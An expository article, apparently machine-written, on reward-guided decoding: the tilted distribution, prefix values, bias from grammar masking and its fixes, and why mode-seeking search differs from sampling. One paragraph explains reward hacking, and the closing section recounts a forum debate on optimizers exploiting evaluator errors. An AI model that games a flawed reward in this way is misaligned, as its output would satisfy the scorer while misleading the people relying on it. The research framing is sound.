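# Reward-guided decoding and the tilted base model: why likely prefixes can lead to poor text

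## Language models, rewards and the tilted distribution

Reward-guided decoding uses a score to steer a language model as it writes, without changing the model itself. The score, or reward, measures the quality of a text, such as how helpful an answer is or whether a calculation is correct. The main difficulty is that the model produces text in small pieces, one after another, while the reward applies to the whole text, so a piece that looks good when it is added can commit the model to a poor ending. The tilted distribution is the standard description of the texts that steering should produce.

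### Tokens, prefixes and the probability of a text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's vocabulary typically contains between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. The prefix is the text written so far. Given a prefix, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure picks one token and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the procedure picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

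After "So long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's worked example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once "all" has joined the prefix, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works at any length. For a text y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T,

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁),

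where the upright bar means "given". The user's question or instruction, the prompt, comes before all this. Every probability and every reward depends on it, but it stays fixed throughout, so the formulas here leave it out.

### Picking the next token

The most direct procedure is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to its probability, so "all" turns up 44% of the time. The probabilities of successive draws multiply as in the formula above, so sampling token by token produces each whole text y with probability exactly p(y). In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses how unusual it is for a purely local procedure to get the global distribution exactly right.

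Sampling exactly from a language model's distribution can produce poor text. At each step, many tokens in the vocabulary make little sense in context. Each is very improbable, but together they have perhaps 3% of the probability. Aboulalaâ calculates that at least one of them is almost certain to appear over 500 tokens, and the model then has to continue from it.

One common remedy is temperature, a number T that adjusts the next-token probabilities before a token is drawn. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T, then renormalises by dividing by the total so that the results again add up to one. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, Jurafsky and Martin show the top token's probability rising from 0.44 at T = 1 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 0.95 at T = 0.1. At T = 100, all four tokens have a probability of 0.25.

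As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable text. In the "So long" example, it does find the most probable two-token continuation, because "all the" has probability 0.34 and nothing that starts with "the" can exceed 0.33. But suppose the best token after "all" had a probability of only 0.5. The greedy continuation would then have probability 0.22, and a continuation starting with "the" would be more probable if its second token had a probability above two thirds. Greedy decoding would miss that continuation because it would already have chosen "all" and has no "undo" (University of Toronto course slides, 2026).

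Beam search hedges against this by keeping the K most probable partial texts. At each step it extends each of them by one token, then keeps the K most probable results. It works well for translation, where the input largely determines the output. It works badly for open-ended writing because the most probable texts tend to be short, repetitive or bland. Aboulalaâ reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned it by 2026.

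### Rewards, and why people steer a frozen model

All of these procedures use only the model's own probabilities. A reward is a separate score r(y) for a finished text. It can come from a simple rule, from a checker that compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or from a reward model, which is a neural network that learns from human preferences to score texts. Each training example for a reward model is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person (or sometimes another model) has marked as better. Training pushes the score of the better response above that of the other.

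Such scores depend on the quality of the comparisons used to train the reward model. One pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a widely used dataset concerns whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred response falsely claims that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies"; the rejected one is "Yes." People also disagree about which response is better. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model is therefore a proxy for what people want, and it inherits errors from its data and makes others.

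Developers can use a reward in two broad ways. They can retrain the language model, usually by reinforcement learning, so that it produces high-reward texts more often. Or they can freeze the model's weights and use the reward to influence the choice of text during generation. The frozen model is called the base model, and p denotes its probabilities.

A retrained model takes no more computation to run than the original, but retraining builds one particular reward into the weights. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue for keeping the model frozen because this is more flexible. They could combine several rewards during generation without new training, and a scorer they had trained for one base model also worked on another. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) point out in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that steering a frozen model also suits cases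 where the reward keeps changing. However, steering requires extra computation for every text.

### Reward minus drift

Maximizing average reward alone is a bad goal for a steered model. Korbak and colleagues observe that the optimal model would put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, or share it among the top texts if several tie. Even with a perfect reward, the model would give the same excellent answer every time it saw a given prompt. In practice, models trained on reward alone lost fluency and variety in tasks ranging from translation to story generation.

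The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for drifting away from the base model. Let π stand for any way of writing texts, that is, any assignment of probabilities to whole texts. Its score is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖p).

The first term is the average reward of the texts that π produces. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

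KL(π‖p) = E_π[log(π(y) / p(y))].

The divergence is the average, over texts sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under π and its probability under the base model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If π gives zero probability to texts that make up half of the base model's probability and doubles the probability of every other text, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If π gives any probability to a text that the base model could not produce, the divergence is infinite, so steering under this objective can only redistribute probability among texts the base model could already produce. The number β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

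The distribution that maximises J has a simple form:

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β), summed over all texts y.

This is the tilted distribution. It takes the base model's probability for each whole text, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and renormalises once, over all texts. To see that it is the optimum, rearrange the definition of q into r(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)) + β log Z and substitute that for the reward in J:

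J(π) = E_π[β log(q(y)/p(y)) + β log Z − β log(π(y)/p(y))] = β log Z − β KL(π‖q).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The other term is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique maximizer of the objective.

Wang and colleagues trace the mathematics to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Korbak and colleagues interpret it for language models by treating the base model as a prior belief about which texts to write, the factor exp(r(y)/β) as evidence, and q as the belief updated on that evidence. This separates defining the target distribution from generating texts from it. If the reward misjudges texts, q is the wrong target, and even with a flawless reward, a poor procedure for generating texts can fail to match q.

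By the last formula, any distribution π scores exactly β KL(π‖q) below the best attainable score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to treat steering as a sampling problem, since doing well on the objective is the same task as sampling from a distribution close to q.

### What β does

Suppose that only two texts are possible. The base model writes the first with probability 0.9, and its reward is 0. It writes the second with probability 0.1, and its reward is 1. The tilt multiplies the second text's weight by exp(1/β) and leaves the first alone, with these results:

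| β | Probability of the second text under the tilted distribution |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 |

With a very large β the rewards hardly count and q is practically the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, q concentrates on the text with the highest reward among those the base model can write, and the collapse that the KL term was there to prevent returns. (Papers differ in notation. Wang and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that their large β is a strong tilt.)

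Between the extremes, each β gives the highest average reward available at its level of KL divergence from the base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows this by restating the objective as maximising the reward while keeping the KL divergence below a set limit. Varying β traces out the best trade-off any method can achieve.

A small β is also risky when the reward is only a proxy, because bad texts that score high get the same exponential boost as good ones. This problem is called reward hacking. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between steering by a faulty reward and steering by the true one grows exponentially with both the size of the error and 1/β.

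Some tasks have a pass-or-fail reward, such as those that require a certain format or ban certain words. The natural tilt then multiplies the probability of each passing text by one and that of each failing text by zero. The result is the base model's distribution restricted to passing texts, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

### Why nobody can simply sample from it

The numerator of q is easy to compute for any single text, using p(y) from the base model, the reward r(y) and a multiplication. Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ texts of exactly 100 tokens, a number with about 470 digits. No computer can go through them all, so nobody can list the tilted probabilities and draw from the list.

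We can sample from q indirectly by generating a whole text with the base model, keeping it with a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β), and starting again if it is rejected. The texts we keep follow q exactly, and we never have to compute Z. However, this can waste so much computation that it becomes impractical. If one base-model text in a million passes a pass-or-fail check, each success takes about a million attempts, and most of that effort goes into finishing texts that went wrong early on.

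Token-level guidance applies the reward while the text is still being generated. In the general form given in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), it adds a multiple of a score for the prefix, including the candidate token, to the logarithm of that token's probability, and renormalises over the vocabulary. A sum over 50,000 tokens is easy to compute. The rule resembles the tilted distribution q, but it renormalises at every step rather than once, and it needs a score for an unfinished text. The exact next-token probabilities of q depend on the rewards of all the texts that could still follow.

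Sampling a text one token at a time from a language model gives the same distribution as sampling whole texts, but picking the most likely token at each step, as greedy decoding does, can miss the most likely text. Is tilting like sampling or like maximising in this respect, and what is lost when a choice at each token replaces reweighting whole texts?

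## Why token-by-token rules miss the tilted distribution

With tilting, as with maximising, choosing well at each token does not in general produce the right result for the whole sequence. Sampling from the base model works one token at a time because the probabilities of all continuations of any token add up to one, so later tokens don't affect how often that token should appear. The tilt multiplies each continuation's probability by a reward factor, and the resulting totals are larger after some tokens than after others. Tokens with larger totals should appear more often, but the base model's next-token probabilities contain no information about those totals.

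### The exact next-token rule

Let x be a prefix, let a be a token that could come next, and write xa for the prefix with that token added. The prefix value V(x) is the average reward factor over the texts that the base model would write from x:

V(x) = E_p[exp(r(y)/β) | y begins with x].

One could estimate V(x) by sampling many completions of x from the base model, scoring each full text and averaging exp(r/β). V is exp(r(y)/β) for a finished text y. For the empty prefix, the average runs over all texts, so V equals the normalising constant Z.

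To get the next-token rule, add up the tilted probabilities of all the texts that begin with x. Each one is p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and p(y) is the probability of writing x times the probability of the rest given x. The sum is therefore

q(x) = p(x) V(x) / Z,

where p(x) is the base model's probability of writing the prefix. The tilted probability of a after x is q(xa) divided by q(x):

q(a | x) = p(a | x) V(xa) / V(x).

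The tilted model multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the value of the extended prefix, then divides by V(x). This divisor is the same for every candidate token and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Probability theorists call this construction a Doob h-transform. It reweights a random process by something that happens later, and here V is the function h. The rule adds log V(xa) to the token's base log-probability. Token-level guidance has the same form, so it would be exact if it scored each prefix as β log V and multiplied that score by 1/β.

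With V available, sampling from the tilted distribution would take little computation. Rohatgi and colleagues compare this approach with generating whole texts and rejecting most of them. The average number of texts generated per accepted text grows with the largest ratio between a text's tilted probability and its base probability. With V, the computation depends on the largest such ratio for a single token. If the tilt doubles the probability of one particular token at each of 100 steps, the ratio for the whole text is 2¹⁰⁰, but the ratio for each token is only 2, so a sampler needs about two draws per token.

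The obstacle is computing V. Developers can train a network to estimate it, but many rules omit V or replace it with something easier to compute.

### A tree with two tokens

A small example shows how much depends on V. Suppose that every text has two tokens and that β = 1. The base model starts with A with probability 0.7 and with B with probability 0.3. Each can have a good or a bad ending, with equal probability. The good ending earns a reward of 1 after A and 3 after B, and both bad endings earn 0. The values are

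V(A) = (e¹ + e⁰)/2 = 1.86 and V(B) = (e³ + e⁰)/2 = 10.54.

Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.7 × 1.86 = 1.30 for A and 0.3 × 10.54 = 3.16 for B. The tilted model therefore starts with B 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the base model.

A rule that applies the reward only when a text is complete can tilt the second token's probabilities correctly, because each candidate for that position finishes a text with a definite reward. But it leaves the first token's probabilities at the base model's 0.7 and 0.3.

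| Text | Reward | Base model | Only the second token tilted | Full tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 1 | 0.350 | 0.512 | 0.213 |
| A, bad ending | 0 | 0.350 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| B, good ending | 3 | 0.150 | 0.286 | 0.675 |
| B, bad ending | 0 | 0.150 | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Average reward | | 0.80 | 1.37 | 2.24 |

The full tilt's advantage is a little smaller on the objective J than in average reward, because the full tilt also moves further from the base model. Its KL divergence is 0.74, against 0.23 when only the second token is tilted. After subtracting the KL penalty, the full tilt scores 1.50 on J and the partial tilt scores 1.14. The remaining gap of 0.36 comes entirely from the first token.

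Greedy decoding starts with A. Even if the reward then guides the second token perfectly, the text gets a reward of 1, and decoding can no longer produce the text with a reward of 3.

A more careful rule might look ahead and score each first token by the average reward of its endings, which is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. Replacing V with the exponentials of these averages would start the text with B 54% of the time, up from 30% but still well short of 71%. The rule has to take the exponential of each reward before averaging, because an even chance of 3 or 0 gives an average factor of 10.54, whereas a certain reward of 1.5 gives only 4.48. With a large β, the tilt is weak and the two calculations nearly agree.

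### Where the error enters

A local rule multiplies each next-token probability by a score s(xa) and divides by that step's total, N(x) = Σ p(a | x) s(xa), summed over the vocabulary. The probability of a whole text y is then p(y) times the product of the scores at each step, divided by the product of the step totals.

When the score is V, each step total N(x) equals V(x), because averaging over the next token and then over the rest of the text is the same as averaging over all continuations at once. Each total therefore cancels the score from the step before, and only exp(r(y)/β)/Z is left. With other scores the totals generally fail to cancel, and each text ends up divided by a number that depends on the route it took. In the tree, tilting only the second token divides the texts that start with A by 1.86 and those that start with B by 10.54. The correct divisor for all four is Z, which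 is 4.46. (Low temperature has the same defect, since it renormalises the powers of the probabilities at each step, while the power distribution renormalises them once over whole texts.)

Researchers met this problem in sequence labelling long before large language models. In sequence labelling, a program assigns a label to each item in a sequence, such as a part of speech to each word of a sentence. Some models gave each possible label a probability based on the previous label and the current word, and normalised these probabilities at every step. In *Conditional Random Fields* (2001), Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira pointed out that such models are biased towards labels with few possible successors, which they called label bias. If a label has only one possible successor, that successor gets a probability of one however badly it fits the next word, so the bad fit does not lower the probability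 of the sequence.

Their remedy, the conditional random field, scores the whole sequence of labels and normalises once. In its usual form, each label interacts only with its neighbours, so a computer can sum over all possible sequences efficiently. A language model conditions every token on the entire prefix, so it can't use the same method to compute the sum.

### Forcing output to obey a grammar

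Grammar constraints let researchers measure the gap exactly. A grammar is a formal set of rules that determines which strings are valid, such as the syntax of a programming language or of JSON, a common data format. Programs that read a language model's output often need it to follow such rules. The reward is pass or fail, so the target is the base model's distribution restricted to valid texts, and V(x) is the probability that the base model, continuing freely from x, would produce a valid text. For a small grammar, researchers can list every valid text and compute both V and the target.

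The standard method, masking, assigns zero probability at each step to every token that would make a valid text impossible, then renormalises the rest. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, note that masking is widely used, including in OpenAI's API. Masking replaces V(xa) in the exact rule with 1 if any valid continuation exists, however improbable, and with 0 if none does.

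Dang and colleagues illustrate the resulting bias with strings of three bits. The base model picks each bit by a fair coin toss, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The valid strings, 001, 010 and 100, each have a base probability of 1/8, so each should have a probability of 1/3 under the constraint. Masking allows both values of the first bit, and each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 1, the only valid string is 100, so it gets a probability of 1/2. After a 0, the strings 001 and 010 are equally likely, so each gets 1/4.

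The exact rule corrects the probabilities of the first bit. A free continuation is valid half the time after 0 and a quarter of the time after 1. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 1/4 and 1/8, so the text should start with 0 two thirds of the time. The two valid strings that start with 0 then get 1/3 each.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula. Masking divides a valid text's base probability by the product of the shares of probability that the mask keeps at each step. For 100, the mask removes half the probability at the second bit and half at the third, so the string's 1/8 is divided by 1/4. For the other two strings, it removes half only at the third bit, so their 1/8 is divided by 1/2. Masking gives the largest boost to texts along which the base model put the most probability on invalid tokens. The effect compounds with length,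 so ten steps at which the mask keeps half the probability multiply a text's probability by 1,024.

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that masking gives the correct next-token probabilities if and only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid text. Even if that chance were only 1%, masking would introduce no error at that step.

Alpay and Senturk give an example in which masking fails, with two valid texts, "a" and "ba". The base model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. It finishes validly 10% of the time after "a" and 1% of the time after "b". Masking allows both first tokens, so it still starts with "b" 40% of the time. Among the base model's valid texts, the share that start with "b" is 0.004/0.064, or about 6%. Alpay and Senturk also show that the KL divergence masking can introduce at one step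 is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest chances of a valid ending. The ratio here is 10, so the bound is about 2.3, while the actual divergence is about 0.47.

### How this looks in code

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, traced the same error in a code-completion model. The task was to complete a function that computes the rank of a matrix, using PyTorch 2.0.0. The model gave 57.44% of its probability to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer contains. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, came second with 19.21%, and `matrix_power`, which raises a matrix to a power, had 0.20%.

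With masking, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70% and became the most probable completion. The mask allowed the first token "matrix", which had a probability of 60.46%, because some valid function names begin that way. After `matrix_`, the model put 99.59% of its probability on "rank", which the mask blocked. Almost all of the 60.46% therefore went to "power", because little else was left. Li and colleagues calculate that the probability of starting with "matrix" should fall from 60.46% to 0.55% once `matrix_rank` is known to be invalid.

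Every output in this example is valid, so a validity test alone would miss the problem. The masked model calls a function that exists but does the wrong thing.

### How large the distortion is

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap by total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the three-bit example it is 1/6, or about 0.17.

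The first test used strings of balanced brackets with at most 16 characters and at most three levels of nesting, of which there are 988. For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters, the distance between the masked distribution and the correct one was 0.996. This is an extreme case, because the unmasked model had about one chance in ten million of writing a valid string. On small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

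In a smaller bracket experiment with a toy language model, masking produced strings that were too long and too deeply nested. Their average length was 5.85, against 2.77 in the correct distribution, and their average nesting depth was 1.72, against 1.09. The mask allows each opening bracket when it comes and forces the closing bracket at a later step, without lowering the string's probability.

Nie and colleagues also checked that masking alone caused the bias. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the output matched the distribution that the masking formula predicts to within 0.007. The bias persists under speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. Speculative decoding reproduces the large model's distribution, so when a mask is applied, it reproduces the masked distribution.

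The gaps were small for simple patterns with many valid continuations. The distortion from masking therefore depends on the model and grammar together, specifically on how much the chance of reaching a valid ending varies among the allowed tokens.

### Learning from dead ends

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early repair for this bias in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They showed that masking distorts a language model's distribution and set out to sample from the correct one. They called V the expected future grammaticality. Their algorithm, ASAp, first assumes that every unexplored continuation is valid, so its first sample is the same as a masked one. When it finds invalid continuations, it subtracts their probability from the values of all the prefixes that lead to them. Its estimates of V start too high and fall towards the true value as samples accumulate.

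ASAp is exact in the limit but can take a long time to get close. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that it works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. When there are many errors, ASAp has to find each one separately, and the number of errors grows exponentially with the length of the text. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

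AdapTrack uses the same kind of estimate but also revises the current text with it. When it finds that much of the probability after a prefix falls on invalid continuations, it recalculates the probabilities of the tokens already chosen and may go back and replace one. It keeps each earlier token with a probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one. In the PyTorch example that ratio is 0.55/60.46, so the token "matrix" is kept only about 0.9% of the time. Otherwise the algorithm picks another first token, most likely the one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

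Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions from version 1 of the TensorFlow library that still exist in version 2 under longer names. The prompts did not specify the version; only the mask did. In the version 2 setting, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B gave the right name 7.16% of the time without a mask, 18.38% with masking and 54.89% with AdapTrack. They designed the test to provoke the problem, since the model usually ranks the short name first and that name is always invalid. On 1,000 completions from real code on GitHub, the figures for the same model were 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3%.

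AdapTrack's gains were smaller on general programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 64.15% of the tasks with a mask that enforces correct data types and 69.18% with AdapTrack. StarCoder2 7B improved from 37.11% to 37.74%. AdapTrack also needed moderately more computation. In the TensorFlow test, it called the language model about 20% more often than masking did in the version 1 setting and about 60% more often in version 2.

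They also compared the output distributions directly on four sets of problems from Park and colleagues. Average KL divergence, which includes an unknown constant shared by all the methods, was 11.46 for masking, 11.90 for ASAp and 9.97 for AdapTrack. ASAp had no advantage over masking on average, even with 2,000 samples for most problems. On one set, which asks for formulas about fixed-length strings of bits, all three methods had similar divergences.

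### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Estimating V before choosing a token avoids having to go back. Nie and colleagues call V "future validity" in this setting. They compared several estimates of it on the bracket task with the toy model, where they could compute the correct answer.

| Estimate of V | Distance from the correct distribution | Extra model calls per token |
|---|---|---|
| None (masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
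| One token ahead, reusing the current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One token ahead, with fresh probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| 4 rollouts per candidate | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| 8 rollouts per candidate | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation | 0.014 | none, computed in advance |

Looking one token ahead helps only slightly because it treats every token still allowed at the next step as a success. This overstates V as masking does, but one step later. On three JSON formats, looking one token ahead increased the distance, in one case from 0.575 to 0.622. In those formats, a single early choice determines which endings remain possible, and one extra token reveals little about them. Rollouts, which are trial continuations to the end of the text, remove most of the error. However, they need at least 43 extra calls per token, which Nie and colleagues acknowledge is far too many for ordinary use.

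Computing V exactly is practical only for grammars with a limited number of cases to track, such as short templates or fields with a fixed list of options. On JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid texts, exact values reduced the distance for Qwen3-8B to zero within numerical precision. For general grammars, Nie and colleagues prove that computing V exactly is as hard as counting the valid strings of a given length, a problem with no known efficient solution. This holds even if the base model ignores the prefix.

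Approximate values must be very accurate when valid endings are rare. If each estimate can be off by up to δ and the average chance of a valid ending among the allowed tokens is m, Nie and colleagues bound the resulting distance at that step by δ/(m − δ). For an error of half a percentage point, the bound is about 0.01 when m is 50%, but it rises to 1 when m is 1%, which is too large to guarantee anything.

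### Borrowing V from a simpler model

Dang and colleagues compute their estimate with a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving among a fixed set of internal states and is simple enough for exact calculation. They train it on samples from the language model so that it roughly imitates that model's probabilities. They also convert the constraint into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. Combining the two gives the probability, under the hidden Markov model, that a text beginning with a given prefix will satisfy the constraint.

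This estimate guides the choice of each token. A particle method then corrects some of the remaining error by generating several texts, called particles, in parallel, weighting them, and replacing low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. The rule that guides token choice is called the proposal, and a better proposal should reduce the number of particles needed.

The experiments modestly support this. One tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could call software functions with the right arguments in JSON. Masking with 16 particles was correct 69.7% of the time, while the new proposal reached 70.5% with four. On a test of writing SQL database queries, the new proposal did better with four particles, at 67.9% against 65.4%. With a single particle it did worse, at 56.2% against 59.8%, because nothing then corrected the simple model's errors.

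Dang and colleagues also addressed a separate weakness of masking. A mask ensures that a valid ending remains possible at some length, but the text may hit its length limit before it reaches one, for instance after a long run of opening brackets. In the JSON experiment, masking with four particles produced valid output 95.3% of the time. A stricter mask, which blocks any token that cannot lead to a valid ending within the limit, raised this to 100%. Compared with unconstrained generation, ordinary masking was 8% slower, the stricter mask was about 10% slower, and the full method with the hidden Markov model was between three and ten times slower.

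### Reading V from the parser

A mask already depends on a parser, the program that tracks a text's position in the grammar. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the parser's internal state to predict whether a text would end validly. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 unconstrained texts from the language model and recorded the parser's state and the next token at every step. They then trained a small classifier on these records to predict whether the finished text would be valid, and this prediction serves as V. Training takes at most five minutes per grammar, and the same classifier works for all later requests with that model and grammar.

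One of their examples, adapted from Park and colleagues, shows how large the correction must be. The valid strings are 00000 and every five-bit string that starts with 1, 17 in all. If the base model tosses a fair coin for each bit, masking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17. Giving the first bit the right probability removes all of this error, because the later bits need no correction beyond masking.

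Özgü and colleagues tested the method with the language model Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits. With a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, it came closer to the correct distribution than masking on 12 of them. Average KL divergence was about 0.16 with masking and 0.04 with the correction. The correction took 2.52 seconds per text, slightly less than masking's 2.97, probably because masking more often leads to long forced endings. ASAp took 16.62 seconds and had an average divergence of about 0.35, but it was given only 100 samples per grammar because it needs so much computation, so this comparison is weak evidence of how accurate it would become with thousands.

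The results on SQL were less consistent. The logistic regression improved on masking in three of four database queries. It did worse on the fourth, the only one that combined several tables, where the divergence rose from 0.251 to 0.375. A parser's state summarises what the grammar permits, but two prefixes in the same state can contain different table names and lead the language model towards different endings. The logistic regression gives both prefixes the same value if the candidate token is the same.

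*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) moved the correction into the language model's weights. It used reinforcement learning on texts produced under the mask, rewarding those that the original model finds probable and from which it can reconstruct the input. On translation into sign-language notation, document classification and the identification of names, greedy decoding from the retrained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than greedy decoding from the originals under the same mask. The method needed no extra computation for each text, but it required changing the model, and its reward favors useful answers instead of the base model's distribution over valid ones.

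## Why the single best-scoring text is a different target

If token-by-token rules fail because they are short-sighted, the obvious cure is to look further ahead and search for the best whole text. With a reward, that means finding the text y with the highest value of

r(y) + β log p(y).

This score resembles the objective J that defines the tilted distribution. It rewards good texts and penalizes improbable ones, with β controlling the strength of the penalty. But finding the highest-scoring text is different from sampling from the tilted distribution, and a perfect search can return a text that a perfect sampler would almost never produce.

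### The missing entropy term

The difference appears when we write out the KL divergence in J:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β E_π[log π(y) − log p(y)] = E_π[r(y) + β log p(y)] + β H(π).

Here H(π) = −E_π[log π(y)] is the entropy of π, which measures how widely π spreads its probability. If π picks evenly among N texts, its entropy is log N. A decoder that always writes the same text y therefore has entropy log 1 = 0, and its J is exactly r(y) + β log p(y). The search maximises J over only these single-text decoders, while the tilted distribution q maximises J over all decoders, including those that gain entropy by varying their output.

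Dividing the search's score by β and subtracting log Z gives log q(y), so the search returns the mode of q, which is its most probable text. If the mode has probability m under q, a decoder that always writes it scores β log(1/m) below the best possible J.

In the previous section's two-token tree, the mode is B with its good ending, and m is 0.675. Always writing that text earns the top reward of 3 but scores 1.10 on J, compared with 1.50 for the full tilt and 1.14 for tilting only the second token. The loss is modest because the tree has only four texts.

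With long sequences, the mode can be very unlike a typical sample. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet it has less than one chance in 10²² of occurring. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable than that. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so together they occur in 8% of runs of 100 tosses, and most other runs have close to the same split.

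### One repetitive text against many natural ones

The same thing can happen with texts. Suppose a pass-or-fail reward accepts one repetitive text and e²⁰⁰ natural texts, giving each the same reward r, and rejects everything else. The repetitive text has a log-probability of −100, and each natural text has a log-probability of −250.

| | Repetitive text | Natural texts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 1 | e²⁰⁰ |
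| Log-probability of each | −100 | −250 |
| Total probability under the base model | e⁻¹⁰⁰ | e⁻⁵⁰ |
| Search score of each | r − 100β | r − 250β |
| J when picking evenly among them | r − 100β | r − 50β |

Search returns the repetitive text, which is e¹⁵⁰ times more probable than any single natural text. Sampling from the tilted distribution favours the natural texts as a group by e⁵⁰ to 1, or about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. The last row of the table shows the effect of the entropy term. Picking evenly among e²⁰⁰ texts has an entropy of 200, which more than makes up for the lower probability of each one.

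A better reward model might help, but search would choose a natural text only if that text's reward exceeded the repetitive text's by more than 150β. A sampler would still be more likely to produce a natural text even if the repetitive text had a higher reward, as long as the difference was less than 50β.

A very small β brings the two goals closer together because the reward then dominates both. They still differ when several texts tie for the top reward, such as when a checker marks many solutions correct. Search then returns the most probable of the tied texts, while sampling draws from all of them in proportion to their base probabilities.

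The distinction also matters when decoders look ahead to the end of the text. Suppose one token leads to the repetitive text and another leads to all the natural ones. A decoder that judges each token by its single best continuation compares −100 with −250 and picks the first token. The exact rule from the previous section multiplies each token's probability by its prefix value V, which accounts for every continuation. It compares e⁻¹⁰⁰ with e⁻⁵⁰ and picks the second token.

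Between sampling and search lies the power distribution, which raises whole-text probabilities to a power α above 1 and renormalises once. Applied to the accepted texts here, it gives the repetitive text a weight of e^(−100α) and the natural texts a combined weight of e^(200 − 250α). The repetitive text takes over once α exceeds 4/3. Doubling every log-probability, with α = 2, already favours it by e¹⁰⁰ to 1. (In experiments covered later, matching the power distribution closely sometimes made answers collapse to very short ones.)

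### An essay in praise of a company

A 2022 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, distinguished the two goals. TurnTrout, in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, had argued against AI systems that search all possible plans for the one that an evaluation procedure rates highest. Every evaluation procedure makes some errors, and the more options a system compares, the more strongly it selects for options that the procedure overrates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

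One commenter thought that human brains choose plans in more or less this way. Another thought that a brain works more like a model that generates plausible plans, guided by a check on whether they would succeed. Maximising the check alone would produce nonsense. This raised the question of whether sampling from a guided model is just a search with an extra penalty term.

A participant argued that sampling from the tilted distribution is basically maximisation. They maximised expected utility minus the KL divergence from a prior distribution over plans, and got the prior multiplied by the exponential of the utility. This correctly derives the tilted distribution with β = 1. A sceptic accepted that this distribution solves a maximisation problem over distributions, but denied that drawing one sample from it maximises anything over samples.

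The counterexample that followed used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company. One method samples five continuations and keeps the one that a sentiment classifier rates most positive. The other scores every possible continuation by its sentiment and log-probability, and takes the best. The commenter expected reasonable essays from the first method and "good good good good..." for 600 tokens from the second. This was a thought experiment, since nobody can score every possible continuation. The comment subtracts a multiple of the log-probability, which would favour improbable texts, but the argument requires adding it.

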